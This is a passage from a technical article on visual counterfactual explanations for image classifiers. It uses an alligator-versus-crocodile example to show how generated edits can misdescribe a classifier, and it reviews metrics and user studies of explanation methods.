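A diffusion model can also use concepts to guide the editing of a picture, by restricting the classifier's influence to chosen concepts and the regions where they appear. If a researcher selects the part of the classifier that responds to snout shape, the intended change already has a name. But someone first has to decide what that part responds to, usually by looking at images that activate it strongly. The label can be wrong for the same reason as the name of an entangled coordinate in a generator.

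### Descriptions that never involved the classifier

A language model can write a fluent contrast from the class names alone. It might describe the crocodile's snout as V-shaped and the alligator's as U-shaped, as the descriptions used by Ben Baruch and colleagues do. Suppose an older list gives the Nile crocodile both a "broad, flat snout" and a "long, pointed snout". The V-shaped and U-shaped descriptions would be more useful to someone learning to identify the animals. The older list might reflect real variation among Nile crocodiles, but "broad, flat snout" also fits an alligator, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

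Neither set is evidence about a particular classifier, because the language model did not receive the classifier or its scores. Even the confused list could happen to include the feature the classifier uses.

Such descriptions are useful as hypotheses to test. "V-shaped snout" can become a concept in CounTEX or an instruction to an image editor. The classifier's scores for the edited photograph then show whether it responds to that feature.

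A vision-language model can give a reason for its label, but the reason may only repeat common descriptions of alligators from its training text. Editing the snout and the reeds separately can test the reason too. If the answer changes to "crocodile" only when the reeds are replaced, the snout did not decide the label, even if the model's explanation still mentions it.

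## How a convincing explanation can misdescribe the classifier

Suppose a generator narrows an alligator's snout in a photograph, and the classifier labels the new picture "crocodile". The picture looks real, and crocodiles do generally have more pointed snouts than alligators. The explanation "It was an alligator because the snout is rounded, not pointed" then seems well supported, but the classifier may have responded mainly to the riverbank.

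Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, warn that users may accept an unfaithful explanation without noticing. They attribute such explanations to methods that fail to meet their own mathematical goals. But a counterfactual can mislead even when the method meets all its goals. In that case the label changes, the picture is realistic and the edit is small, but the change the user notices isn't the one that affected the classifier.

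### Changes that come from the generator

Moving along an entangled direction in a generator's latent code may both narrow the snout and turn the riverbank to sand. If the classifier depends mainly on the bank, the sand changes the label, but a user who knows what crocodiles look like may attribute the change to the snout.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, illustrate the problem with a classifier for blond hair. In its training photographs, blond hair often goes with heavy make-up and being female, and a method that moves straight across the classifier's boundary tends to change all three together. One such method is the diffusion autoencoder (DAE). When its edits changed the classifier's prediction, they also changed a second model's prediction 95.4% of the time, so few were adversarial examples that worked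 on only one network. But DAE scored only 20.8 out of 100 for sparsity, which is high when one attribute changes much more than the others.

A diffusion model can produce the same confusion without a shared direction, because it redraws each part of a picture to fit the rest. Once the classifier has made the bank look sandier, the model may narrow the snout only because narrow snouts and sand appeared together in its training photographs. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, a 2019 paper, describes the general risk that some changes appear only because they make the real cause more likely, and that people then mistake them for the cause.

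A control run without guidance from the classifier does not rule this out, because the bank stays reedy and nothing in the picture favours a narrow snout. The snout therefore narrows only in the guided runs, which would also happen if the classifier responded to snouts.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that these methods explain one black box with another. They tested a GAN on brain scans and photographs of skin. The edited images resembled one another much more closely than the originals did, which suggests that the GAN had learned one simple transformation and applied it to almost everything. Kelly and colleagues add that shortcuts in the classifiers may also have made the edits more uniform.

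The visible edit may even have no effect on the label. In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues give the example of an image generator that adds a blob resembling a bus. If the label changes, the classifier may have recognised a bus, or it may have reacted to some other change in the pixels. Likewise, a diffusion model could draw a convincing narrow snout while a faint pattern elsewhere in the picture changes the label.

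### Changes that come from a helper model

Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method, DVCE, often steers along 0.87v + 0.5r, where v points along the explained classifier's gradient and r, at right angles to v, comes from the robust helper classifier. A very small move along r therefore leaves the explained classifier's score unchanged. If a small step along v would raise the logarithm of the crocodile probability by 0.10, a step of the same length in the combined direction raises it by about 0.087, all from the v component.

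Suppose that v is a pattern too faint to see and r narrows the snout. The user sees a narrower snout, although the narrowing contributed nothing to the score at that step. In practice, narrowing the snout may involve both directions, and each later step starts from a different image. The formula therefore shows that the helper could supply the visible change, but not how often it does. Narrower cones often produced no visible features of the new class, which is consistent with the helper supplying them.

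Helper models can also distort the description of an edit. Goldwasser and Hooker train a separate model to predict each attribute, then compare its outputs for the original image x and the counterfactual x′. For a yes-or-no attribute, the score is

φ = g(x′) − g(x)

If the model g for "narrow snout" gives 0.2 before the edit and 0.9 after it, φ is 0.7. This large change in g's output doesn't show that the classifier responded to the snout. If g learned from photographs in which narrow snouts usually appeared on sand, adding sand could raise φ even if the snout stayed the same. Goldwasser and Hooker stress that the attribute models must work well on new images, but even a perfect model would describe only the edit, not how it affected the classifier.

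Automatically generated names for image features can also mislead. Bender and colleagues examined a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars, using features that an existing tool had named. Editing photographs along the features called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the railway car. The feature called "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not just any rails in the picture. A text encoder's "narrow snout" could mislead in the same way.

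### One of several changes, or no change at all

An explanation can also mislead by showing only one of several edits that work. The toy classifier for snouts and swamps had three, and a user who saw only the snout edit would not learn that the background mattered. Goldwasser and Hooker connect this to the Rashomon effect, in which one outcome has several valid but conflicting explanations. Bove and colleagues note that an explanation's provider could exploit this. For example, a company selling a wildlife camera could show the snout edit and leave out the riverbank edit. Methods that produce several distinct counterfactuals, such as DiVE, reduce this risk.

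A language model can write an explanation about snouts from general knowledge alone, without using an edited image. Even if it receives the pictures from before and after an edit, it may mention the snout because descriptions of crocodiles usually do, and ignore the riverbank that the edit added. By contrast, the concept "water" in the explanation for the zebra labelled "African crocodile" came from the classifier's internal numbers.

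### What flip rates and realism scores miss

Neither the flip rate nor FID shows which change caused a flip. A generator that always adds sand and a narrow snout together could score well on both, and so could a method whose helper model narrows the snout. An edit that shows only one of several causes also counts as a success. Neither score covers the written explanation, so a sentence based on general knowledge could accompany the best-scoring pictures and still misdescribe the classifier.

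Spanos and colleagues compare several methods on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. One of them, ACE, flipped the classifier's answer for 99.9% of images, with an FID of 1.02. Spanos and colleagues argue that even such results give no guarantee about which meaningful features the classifier uses.

COUT is closer to what we need because it falls when the most heavily changed pixels have little effect on the classifier's answer. But if the snout and the bank change equally, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

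### Planting a cue and looking for it

It is easier to judge an explanation when researchers already know what the classifier relies on. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests methods by planting a misleading cue in the training images. Its three requirements come from a 1993 paper by Swartout and Moore on explaining expert systems:

- **Fidelity:** The edit is plausible, and the classifier responds to it strongly. An edit that works only because of a small irregularity in the classifier's scores does not count.
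- **Understandability:** Only a few meaningful features change.
- **Sufficiency:** The user gets several different counterfactuals, enough to act on.

In the first experiment, the researchers added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. In the second, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a square, which correlated with the brightness of the much larger background. The third used tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

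To check fidelity, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and counted how many of the successful edits also flipped the second network's prediction. They also measured how often each method changed the more prominent of the two features, as a percentage of how often that feature dominated the classifier's decision. A percentage near 100 is best.

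The last measure, gain, shows whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers uses them to produce new training data, and the classifier then learns from these data. The researchers test it on images without the planted link:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20/40, or 50%.

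The table compares DiME with the paper's own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). All the classifiers are ResNet-18 networks.

| Planted cue | Method | Flip rate | Flips confirmed by second network | Dominant-feature score | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
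| Background brightness | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Hospital | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

With the copyright tag, DiME flipped the classifier in 88.5% of attempts, but the second network confirmed only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11 for every 100 attempts. With the hospital cue, DiME had a much higher flip rate than SCE but was the less useful method, since learning from its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse.

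Confirmed flips can still show the wrong feature. Without its limit on the number of changes, SCE still flipped every image in the background-brightness test. The second network confirmed 93.6% of the flips, but the dominant-feature score fell from 103.9% to 25.8%.

These measures may favour SCE, because its search follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier and the confirming network is also an imitation. Bender and colleagues call such scores "necessary but not sufficient", since a meaningless edit can score well if it works on both networks. They give more weight to gain, but the simulated user already has the answers, so a high gain doesn't show that a person would notice the copyright tag.

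Bender and colleagues also use a stricter kind of flip, in which the edited picture must change the real classifier's answer and a separate image model must confirm that the intended feature changed in the requested direction. For the railway cars, 40 verified flips identified the view down the track as a shortcut. Correcting for it raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, averaged across groups of images with and without the view.

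The experiments also include a classifier for crocodiles and lizards that is known to rely on the setting. The stricter flip would still leave room for error with a pair like this, because it confirms that the snout became narrower but doesn't require the riverbank to stay the same.

### Where people and classifiers change their answers

People may also misread a counterfactual because they would have changed their own answer at a different point. Spanos and colleagues tested this by editing driving scenes one object at a time. Their method, V-CECE, starts with a scene labelled "stop" and finds a similar one labelled "move". It then lists the objects to add, remove or replace, choosing the set of edits with the lowest total weight. Replacing an object has a lower weight if the old and new objects are closely related in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

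A diffusion model makes the edits one at a time until the classifier changes its answer. Volunteers look at the same sequence and mark where they think the answer should change. DenseNet, a convolutional network, changed its answer after an average of 5.22 edits, while volunteers marked the change after 2.21. For Swin, a transformer network, the averages were 6.31 and 2.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model from 2024, was closer to people, at 2.19 edits compared with 1.33.

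In one scene, a car blocked the road. People thought that removing it should change the answer to "move", and Claude's answer changed once the car was gone. DenseNet's answer changed only after six steps, by which time the diffusion model had also removed some pavement and a building and added a halo. A user who saw only the first and last pictures might conclude that removing the car had changed DenseNet's answer, although that alone had not been enough.

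The same could happen with the alligator. A person might switch to "crocodile" once the snout narrows, while the classifier switches only after the bank changes too. If both changes appear in the final picture, the person may assume the classifier switched for the same reason they did.

The results do not show that DenseNet ignores objects. Later pictures contained more editing errors, and the network may have responded to those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped plan the edits, for instance by deciding where to place new objects, and this may have favoured Claude as a classifier. Spanos and colleagues call their group of volunteers modest in size and treat the findings as early evidence.

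### Changing the snout and the riverbank separately

Bove and colleagues recommend checking an explanation's faithfulness before its other qualities, partly because developers can do this without recruiting users. For the alligator photograph, a simple check needs four pictures, which combine each snout (original or narrower) with each riverbank (original or new). The invented numbers below are the alligator logit minus the crocodile logit, so a negative number means the classifier predicts "crocodile".

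| | Original bank | New bank |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Original snout** | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Narrow snout** | +1.6 | −0.9 |

Narrowing the snout lowers the lead by 0.4 on either bank, and changing the bank lowers it by 2.5 with either snout. Together they lower it by 2.9, and the snout accounts for about 14% of that. Changing the bank alone is enough to switch the classifier's label from alligator to crocodile, but narrowing the snout alone is not.

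A typical counterfactual method would show only the original picture and one in which both the snout and the bank have changed. "Because the snout is rounded" would seem to fit this pair, but it would be misleading. A better explanation would be "On this other bank, the classifier would have labelled the same animal a crocodile."

The two effects are not always additive. If changing only the bank left a lead of +1.5 and the other three numbers stayed the same, narrowing the snout would lower the lead by 0.4 on the original bank but by 2.4 on the new one. Neither change alone would flip the label, so the explanation would have to mention both.

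### How the check can go wrong

The calculation assumes that each edit changes only the feature it is labelled with. An image editor that replaces the bank might also relight the animal, dry its skin or expose its lower teeth. Suppose the bank edit also exposes the teeth, and this accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 drop. The table would look the same, but the bank itself would account for only 1.0.

A researcher can test for this by pasting the original animal's pixels onto the new bank. If the lead rises from −0.5 to about +1.0, most of the earlier drop came from unintended changes to the animal. She should also check the animal's outline for a visible seam, since the classifier may respond to it.

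Another useful control is to replace the reeds with different reeds. If this lowers the lead from 2.0 to 1.3, redrawing the background can shift the lead by 0.7 even when the type of bank stays the same. The snout's smaller effect of 0.4 would then be hard to attribute to anything but the editing process.

The size of the edit matters too. Comparing a slight narrowing of the snout with a completely new bank makes the bank seem more important than it would if the snout were changed by a realistic amount. Measurements of real crocodiles can help set a suitable snout width, and repeating the check on other photographs would show whether the result is specific to one animal or bank.

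### Narrowing the snout in steps

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, avoid choosing a single size of edit. They give an image editor a text instruction and gradually increase how strongly it follows the instruction. After each step, they record the classifier's output. Their score is the average size of the change:

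score = (1/n) Σ |∇F(Iₓ)|

Here n is the number of pictures, Iₓ is the picture at step x, and ∇F is an estimate of how fast the output changes at that step. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

As a simplified example, suppose the snout narrows in equal steps across five pictures, with leads of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. Across five others, the bank gradually changes, with leads of 2.0, 1.8, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.5. The average change per step is 0.1 for the snout and about 0.63 for the bank. In the bank series, the label flips between the third and fourth pictures.

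The score uses absolute values because an effect can reverse. Penzel and Denzler give the example of turning a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. A classifier might predict an older age for grey hair but a younger one again for white or platinum-blonde hair. Comparing only the first and last pictures could miss these changes. Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the pictures 10,000 times and compare the resulting scores with the original score to separate a systematic response from noise.

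Researchers trained one classifier on photographs of dark cats and light dogs, and another on light cats and dark dogs, so that fur colour predicted the animal. They trained a third on the original mixture. When they darkened the fur of one light-coloured dog, both biased classifiers changed their answers, but the third did not. Changing the brightness of the background changed no classifier's answer.

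For that dog, the unbiased classifier's score for fur colour was 0.0099, nearly as high as the biased classifiers' scores of 0.0109 and 0.0110. A high score therefore shows that the output changed, but not that the property decided the label. The difference was clearer when Penzel and Denzler averaged the scores over all the dark cats in the test set, which gave 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

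Penzel and Denzler also tested whether the score could identify edits that change a classifier's answer. On the two biased classifiers, it was correct 84.3% and 82.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% and 67.1% for the best heat-map method. On the unbiased classifier, the two approaches were almost equal. These figures use the best threshold for each method, so accuracy on new images may be lower.

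The method works only if someone names the property in advance, so a researcher who never thinks of the riverbank will not test it. The editor can also make mistakes, so someone has to check whether only the snout is changing. The method is more useful for testing a suspected cause than for finding one, but a faster method that produces many rough counterfactuals can suggest what to test.

### Unrealistic but faithful pictures

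A counterfactual can reveal a fault in a classifier even if it looks unrealistic. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an edit that makes a watermark more visible but leaves the person's expression unchanged, and the smile classifier changes its answer. The study calls this a "false" counterfactual because the smile has not changed. But it may still explain the classifier accurately, since it suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

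Kelly and colleagues make a similar argument for testing medical classifiers. Their method, which needs no generator, finds a similar image in the target class and identifies a small set of its pixels that is enough for the classifier to assign that class. It then gradually moves the pixel values in a chosen patch of the query image towards the values in that set. The patch may look odd, but if it flips the label, a small and medically meaningless change was enough to do so. The best version flipped the label on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and its edits stayed closer to the originals than the GAN or diffusion edits did.

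A counterfactual method might change the shading around an alligator's snout without making the snout narrower. An engineer would learn which part of the image the classifier is sensitive to, but not whether it responds to the snout's width, the teeth or the skin. The altered area might also look so unlike the training photographs that the engineer could infer little about how the classifier treats real animals.

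*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, a 2023 paper, prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility. It defines a counterfactual as faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the target class, whether or not this matches the real data. If a classifier has learned to associate crocodiles with sand, then placing an alligator on sand, without changing the animal, could produce a faithful counterfactual for "crocodile". The label would be wrong, but the image would help an engineer find the classifier's mistake.

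Faithfulness is not enough, because a faithful edit can still be invisible. The 2025 paper *Looking in the mirror* describes the opposite problem, in which generators produce plausible-looking counterfactuals that often do not match the model's decision logic.

People can learn about the animals from a plausible picture even if the classifier relies on the bank. The caption should then say crocodiles generally have narrower snouts, without claiming this explains the classifier's answer. Someone who knows the animals should also check the picture, because a generator that produces realistic images can still get the jaw or teeth wrong.

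## What experiments with ordinary users have found

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. Experiments on whether explanations help have produced different results, partly because the participants were given different tasks. Some learn to tell two classes apart, some predict what a classifier will do or look for its biases, and others only rate the explanation.

### Learning to tell two classes apart

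Goyal and colleagues taught people to distinguish pairs of bird species, labeled Alpha and Bravo. In training, participants saw a photograph beside one example of each species and chose which species it showed. After a wrong choice, they received one of three kinds of feedback: a message that they were wrong, a Grad-CAM heat map, or two photographs marked with the regions the swapping method had picked. The second photograph showed a bird of the other species in a similar pose. For our reptiles, the photographs would show an alligator and a crocodile from the same angle, perhaps with a box around each snout.

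In each session, participants saw nine training photographs, then classified five more from memory, without examples or feedback. The main study involved 26 graduate students of machine learning, who averaged 6.2 sessions. A smaller study involved nine people with no knowledge of the field.

| Feedback after a wrong choice | Test accuracy, 26 students | Test accuracy, 9 others |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 71.1% | 61.7% |
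| Grad-CAM heat map | 74.3% | – |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% | 72.4% |

Each test question is worth 20 percentage points, so the students' gain of 7.7 points over no explanation is about 0.4 of a question per test. Goyal and colleagues report that this difference was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the 95% researchers usually require. For the comparison with Grad-CAM, the level was 51%, so the study gives almost no reason to prefer counterfactual regions to a heat map. The gain was larger in the second study, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

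The experiment's design may also have hidden part of the explanations' benefit. Participants saw an explanation only after a mistake, so those who guessed well in training saw few of them.

Wang and Vasconcelos report that SCOUT's maps raised learners' accuracy from chance to 95% in a teaching experiment. A gain measured from chance includes whatever people learn from labelled photographs alone, so we can't compare it with Goyal and colleagues' figures, which isolate the effect of the feedback.

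### Which foil helps people learn

The best evidence on the choice of foil comes from a study that didn't use images. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the most suitable of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and prefers indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the group setting. A contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better for flexibility.

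The researchers analysed data from 628 people, each in one of five conditions. Everyone answered five questions unaided, then 14 with whatever help their condition provided, then five more unaided. The table gives accuracy on the last five, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| Help with the 14 middle questions | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Contrast with the choice a model predicted people would make | 47% |
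| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown afterwards | 43% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Participants learned significantly more with each of the three kinds of contrast than with no AI, but not with one-sided explanations. They also learned more with the predicted foil than with one-sided explanations (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2% of the time if the two were equally good).

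The evidence that a well-chosen foil beats a random one is weaker, at p = 0.09. Buçinca and colleagues think the gap was small because even a random exercise met some of the character's needs. A random foil for an image classifier can be much less sensible. A random class from ImageNet might be "teapot", and explaining why an alligator is not a teapot would not help the visitor.

Using the participant's own choice as the foil removed the need to guess, but it did not lead to significantly more learning than using the predicted foil, or even than one-sided explanations. People also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI when they received criticism of a choice they had already made. A zoo display could therefore reasonably use "crocodile" as the foil without first asking visitors what they have in mind, though this would suit some visitors better than others.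 Buçinca and colleagues used one model of the average person, although people's choices varied widely, and they suggest that a personal model might work better.

None of the contrastive explanations protected people from the AI's mistakes. The simulated AI was wrong on about four of the 14 middle questions. On those questions, people followed its answer 54% to 59% of the time, with no significant difference between contrastive and one-sided explanations. They answered 14% of those questions correctly, compared with 29% for people who had no AI.

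The foil could not help here, because the researchers had made it an even worse choice than the AI's wrong suggestion. The same would happen if a classifier with no caiman class had to label a caiman. "Alligator rather than crocodile" would give the visitor two wrong answers to choose between, and a clear explanation of the snout might make "alligator" more convincing.

The benefit of contrasts also varied between people. With the predicted foil, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views reached 52% on the final questions, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The study covered one session and one task, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasts.

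### Finding out what a classifier relies on

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people work out which features influence an image classifier's answers. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, so participants had no prior knowledge of them. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs sits inwards or outwards along the body.

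The researchers correlated two other features with the classes in the training pictures. Where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Where the legs were clear, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks than Peekies. After training a classifier, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. The classifier's answer flipped in 41.7% of cases when they changed the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. The background's effect had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant, along with the animal's posture.

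Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Each person saw one of three kinds of display:

- **Counterfactuals:** Each row showed one animal changing step by step as the classifier's logit moved from one class to the other.
- **Sorted pictures:** Fifty unedited pictures stood in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- **Concepts:** Example pictures had highlighted regions for features that an algorithm had found inside the network.

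The researchers analysed responses from 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, excluding those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. The table shows how many judged each attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
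| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | | **84.5%** | **80.8%** | **32.2%** |

Overall, counterfactuals did not help people significantly more than the sorted pictures did (p = 0.44). They helped people find the two strongest influences, leg position and colour, but also led more of them to think the background mattered. With the concept displays, people scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own, and could not tell whether a highlighted animal meant colour, shape or posture. Because these concepts were shown as highlighted regions, the result provides little evidence about explanations in words.

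The errors about the background came from very slight changes to it in the edited pictures. On a scale where leg position changed by 0.66 and colour by 0.44, the background changed by 0.045. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too small to matter.

A separate generator could not have caused this, because Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can run its own calculations backwards to turn changed features into a picture. So even a counterfactual that comes straight from the classifier can mislead people about an irrelevant feature. In an edited alligator photograph, a slightly sandier bank could be decisive or unimportant, and users cannot tell which from how visible the change is.

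In their written reasons, many participants assumed that a relevant attribute had to fit every picture, so they ruled out colour after seeing a single blue Stretchy. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A classifier can rely on a cue that is usually but not always present, so one crocodile photographed among reeds could mislead someone into thinking the classifier ignores the riverbank.

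Any new explanation method should have to outperform the sorted display, which takes little work to make. An engineer could sort her photographs by the alligator logit minus the crocodile logit and look for sand at one end and reeds at the other. She would still need to edit the bank in a photograph to separate its effect from that of everything else that varies between the photographs.

People who find a bias in a classifier may still be willing to use it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked whether a classifier was fit for use, and participants said yes even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore dropped this question from the main study.

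Many earlier tests used an easier task. Singla and colleagues, for instance, asked people to identify the property that changed across a series of faces, such as smiling. Sixt and colleagues object that this shows only whether people can interpret the explanation, not what they have learned about the classifier. The same limit applies to the StylEx user studies, in which people could generally recognise and describe what a style coordinate changed. Someone can correctly say "the snout gets narrower" without knowing how much the snout affects the classifier.

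*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied interactive explanations with 24 participants and pictures of birds. Users could select a different attribute and see whether the explanation changed along with the bird. In the snout example, this would let a user change the riverbank without changing the snout. The explanations were mock-ups, which made them easy to control but means the study cannot show that people learned how a real classifier works.

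### Predicting the classifier's next answer

A counterfactual shows what matters to the classifier, but people may also need to see what doesn't. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, tested this with a classifier that separates ankle boots from sneakers. Alongside counterfactuals, they generated what they call alterfactual explanations, which change the picture as much as possible without affecting the classifier's answer. A shoe might change colour completely and still be a boot to the classifier. In simplified notation, an alterfactual is the picture a that makes d(x, a) as large as possible while meeting two conditions:

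M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

Here x is the original picture, M gives the classifier's answer, and B is the boundary between the classes. The second condition is supposed to keep relevant features fixed, since changing one would normally move the picture towards or away from the boundary.

The study had 131 participants, aged 18 to 29, in four groups. One group saw no explanation, one saw counterfactuals, one saw alterfactuals and one saw both types. Each person predicted the classifier's answer for eight shoes, four of which it had labelled wrongly.

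People who saw alterfactuals predicted better than people who saw no explanation, by 0.79 standard deviations. People who saw both alterfactuals and counterfactuals did better than the no-explanation group by 0.97 standard deviations, and better than people who saw only counterfactuals by 0.69. Mertes and colleagues report no significant advantage for counterfactuals alone over no explanation.

Alterfactuals alone also beat counterfactuals alone, by 0.51 standard deviations, but this result is less secure. Its p-value was 0.042, and four groups allow six comparisons. Correcting for multiple comparisons by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six would require a p-value below about 0.008. The other three differences would still be significant.

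The explanations may also have revealed some of the answers. Participants could see them while making predictions, and the generator had learned to make each alterfactual resemble the class the classifier had assigned. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual might look like a boot. A participant could then predict "boot" from the picture alone, without understanding the mistake.

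For an alligator, a useful alterfactual would show the same animal on sand, in different light and with darker skin, still labelled "alligator". This would be evidence against the suspicion that the label depends on the riverbank. But as Mertes and colleagues acknowledge, the distance condition does not guarantee that every changed feature was irrelevant. In the earlier two-feature classifier, for example, reducing snout breadth from 0.8 to 0.65 lowers the score by 0.6, and increasing the share of swamp from 0.7 to 1 raises it by 0.6, so the score stays at 1.2. The changed picture meets both conditions, but a viewer might conclude that the classifier ignores snouts and swamps when it uses both.

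The groups did not differ in their general knowledge of the classifier. Even participants who saw no explanation did very well when asked which features mattered overall, perhaps because they already knew how boots differ from sneakers. Most people who know about alligators could probably name the snout just as easily. The explanations made a difference only when participants had to predict the classifier's answers for particular pictures, including its wrong answers.

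Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to limit how much explanations give away the answer by showing them to some participants only with the training examples. Other participants also saw them during the test. The explanations were saliency maps, not counterfactuals, and the participants had experience with machine learning. In one task, they chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the classifier's answer.

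Without explanations, people were right 67.8% of the time in the first task and 56.9% in the second. Across the six conditions with maps, accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 80.0% in the first task and from 54.2% to 68.1% in the second. No difference was significant after correction, even with artificial maps that the researchers designed to point to the right answer. The study was small, with a margin of roughly 10 percentage points on each figure, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

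The maps may even have distracted people from a simple pattern. When the classifier had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring the image did not change its answer. Of the participants who saw no explanations, 83.3% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw ordinary saliency maps. Someone studying boxes around snouts could similarly fail to notice that every animal on sand gets the same label.

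*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also found no clear benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. It compared no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals (which give one alternative value) and interval counterfactuals (which give a range). Only the interval version significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust over no explanation. For a snout, the nearest equivalent would be a series of pictures showing the range of widths that the classifier labels "crocodile". That might help people predict its answer for a new animal better than one edited picture would, but this would need testing on images.

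Diffusion models make more realistic counterfactuals than the methods in these experiments, but there is little evidence that people learn more from them. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, evaluations of visual counterfactuals have mostly measured how small the edits are and how good the images look. Augustin and colleagues asked judges to rate DVCE's pictures, and Spanos and colleagues asked volunteers to mark where their own answers would change. Neither task tests whether seeing the edits helps people predict the classifier's answers. More realistic edits could help people learn or could make an irrelevant change more convincing.

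### Why satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding

People can learn more from one explanation than from another without being more satisfied with it. In the shoe study, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both together. These scores did not differ significantly, although people who saw both kinds predicted the classifier's answers much better than people who saw only counterfactuals.

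Buçinca and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. People who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (−0.09). People who felt more connected to the AI, on a measure that included trust, tended to be more accurate while the AI was helping (0.26), but also to follow its wrong suggestions more often (0.22). Both correlations could arise because people who trust an AI follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

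People judge explanations partly by whether they make the cause clear. But Tim Miller points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that cognitive biases also lead people to prefer certain kinds of explanation. "Because the snout is rounded, not pointed" is short, familiar and roughly correct about the animals. A visitor would probably rate it above "because the bank is reedy", even if the riverbank determined the classifier's answer.

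In their test of CoCoX, Akula, Wang and Zhu distinguished satisfaction with an explanation from "justified trust", which depends on whether people can reliably predict the network's answers, including when it will fail. People can be satisfied without being able to do this, so the choice of measure matters when researchers claim that an explanation increases trust.

Ratings are still useful for finding explanations that people cannot follow. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals from 167 people to compare with automatic scores. Each counterfactual was a table with the changed values highlighted, accompanied by a short description. Participants used a four-point scale to answer questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. An automatic score that agreed with these ratings would help developers find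 explanations that people like, but not necessarily ones that teach them how the classifier behaves.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people begin by assuming an AI will decide as they would, which the paper calls belief projection. They then interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given themselves. This theory helps explain why a familiar reason can be persuasive.

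In the main experiment, participants saw a photograph and guessed which of two labels a classifier had given it. One label was correct, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, its second choice. One group saw only the photograph, while another also saw a saliency map. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the 89 photographs, so participants who assumed that it agreed with them would often have been wrong.

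Other participants outlined the regions they thought important for each label. The researchers averaged these outlines to estimate the explanation that people would have given, then combined everything with Bayes' rule:

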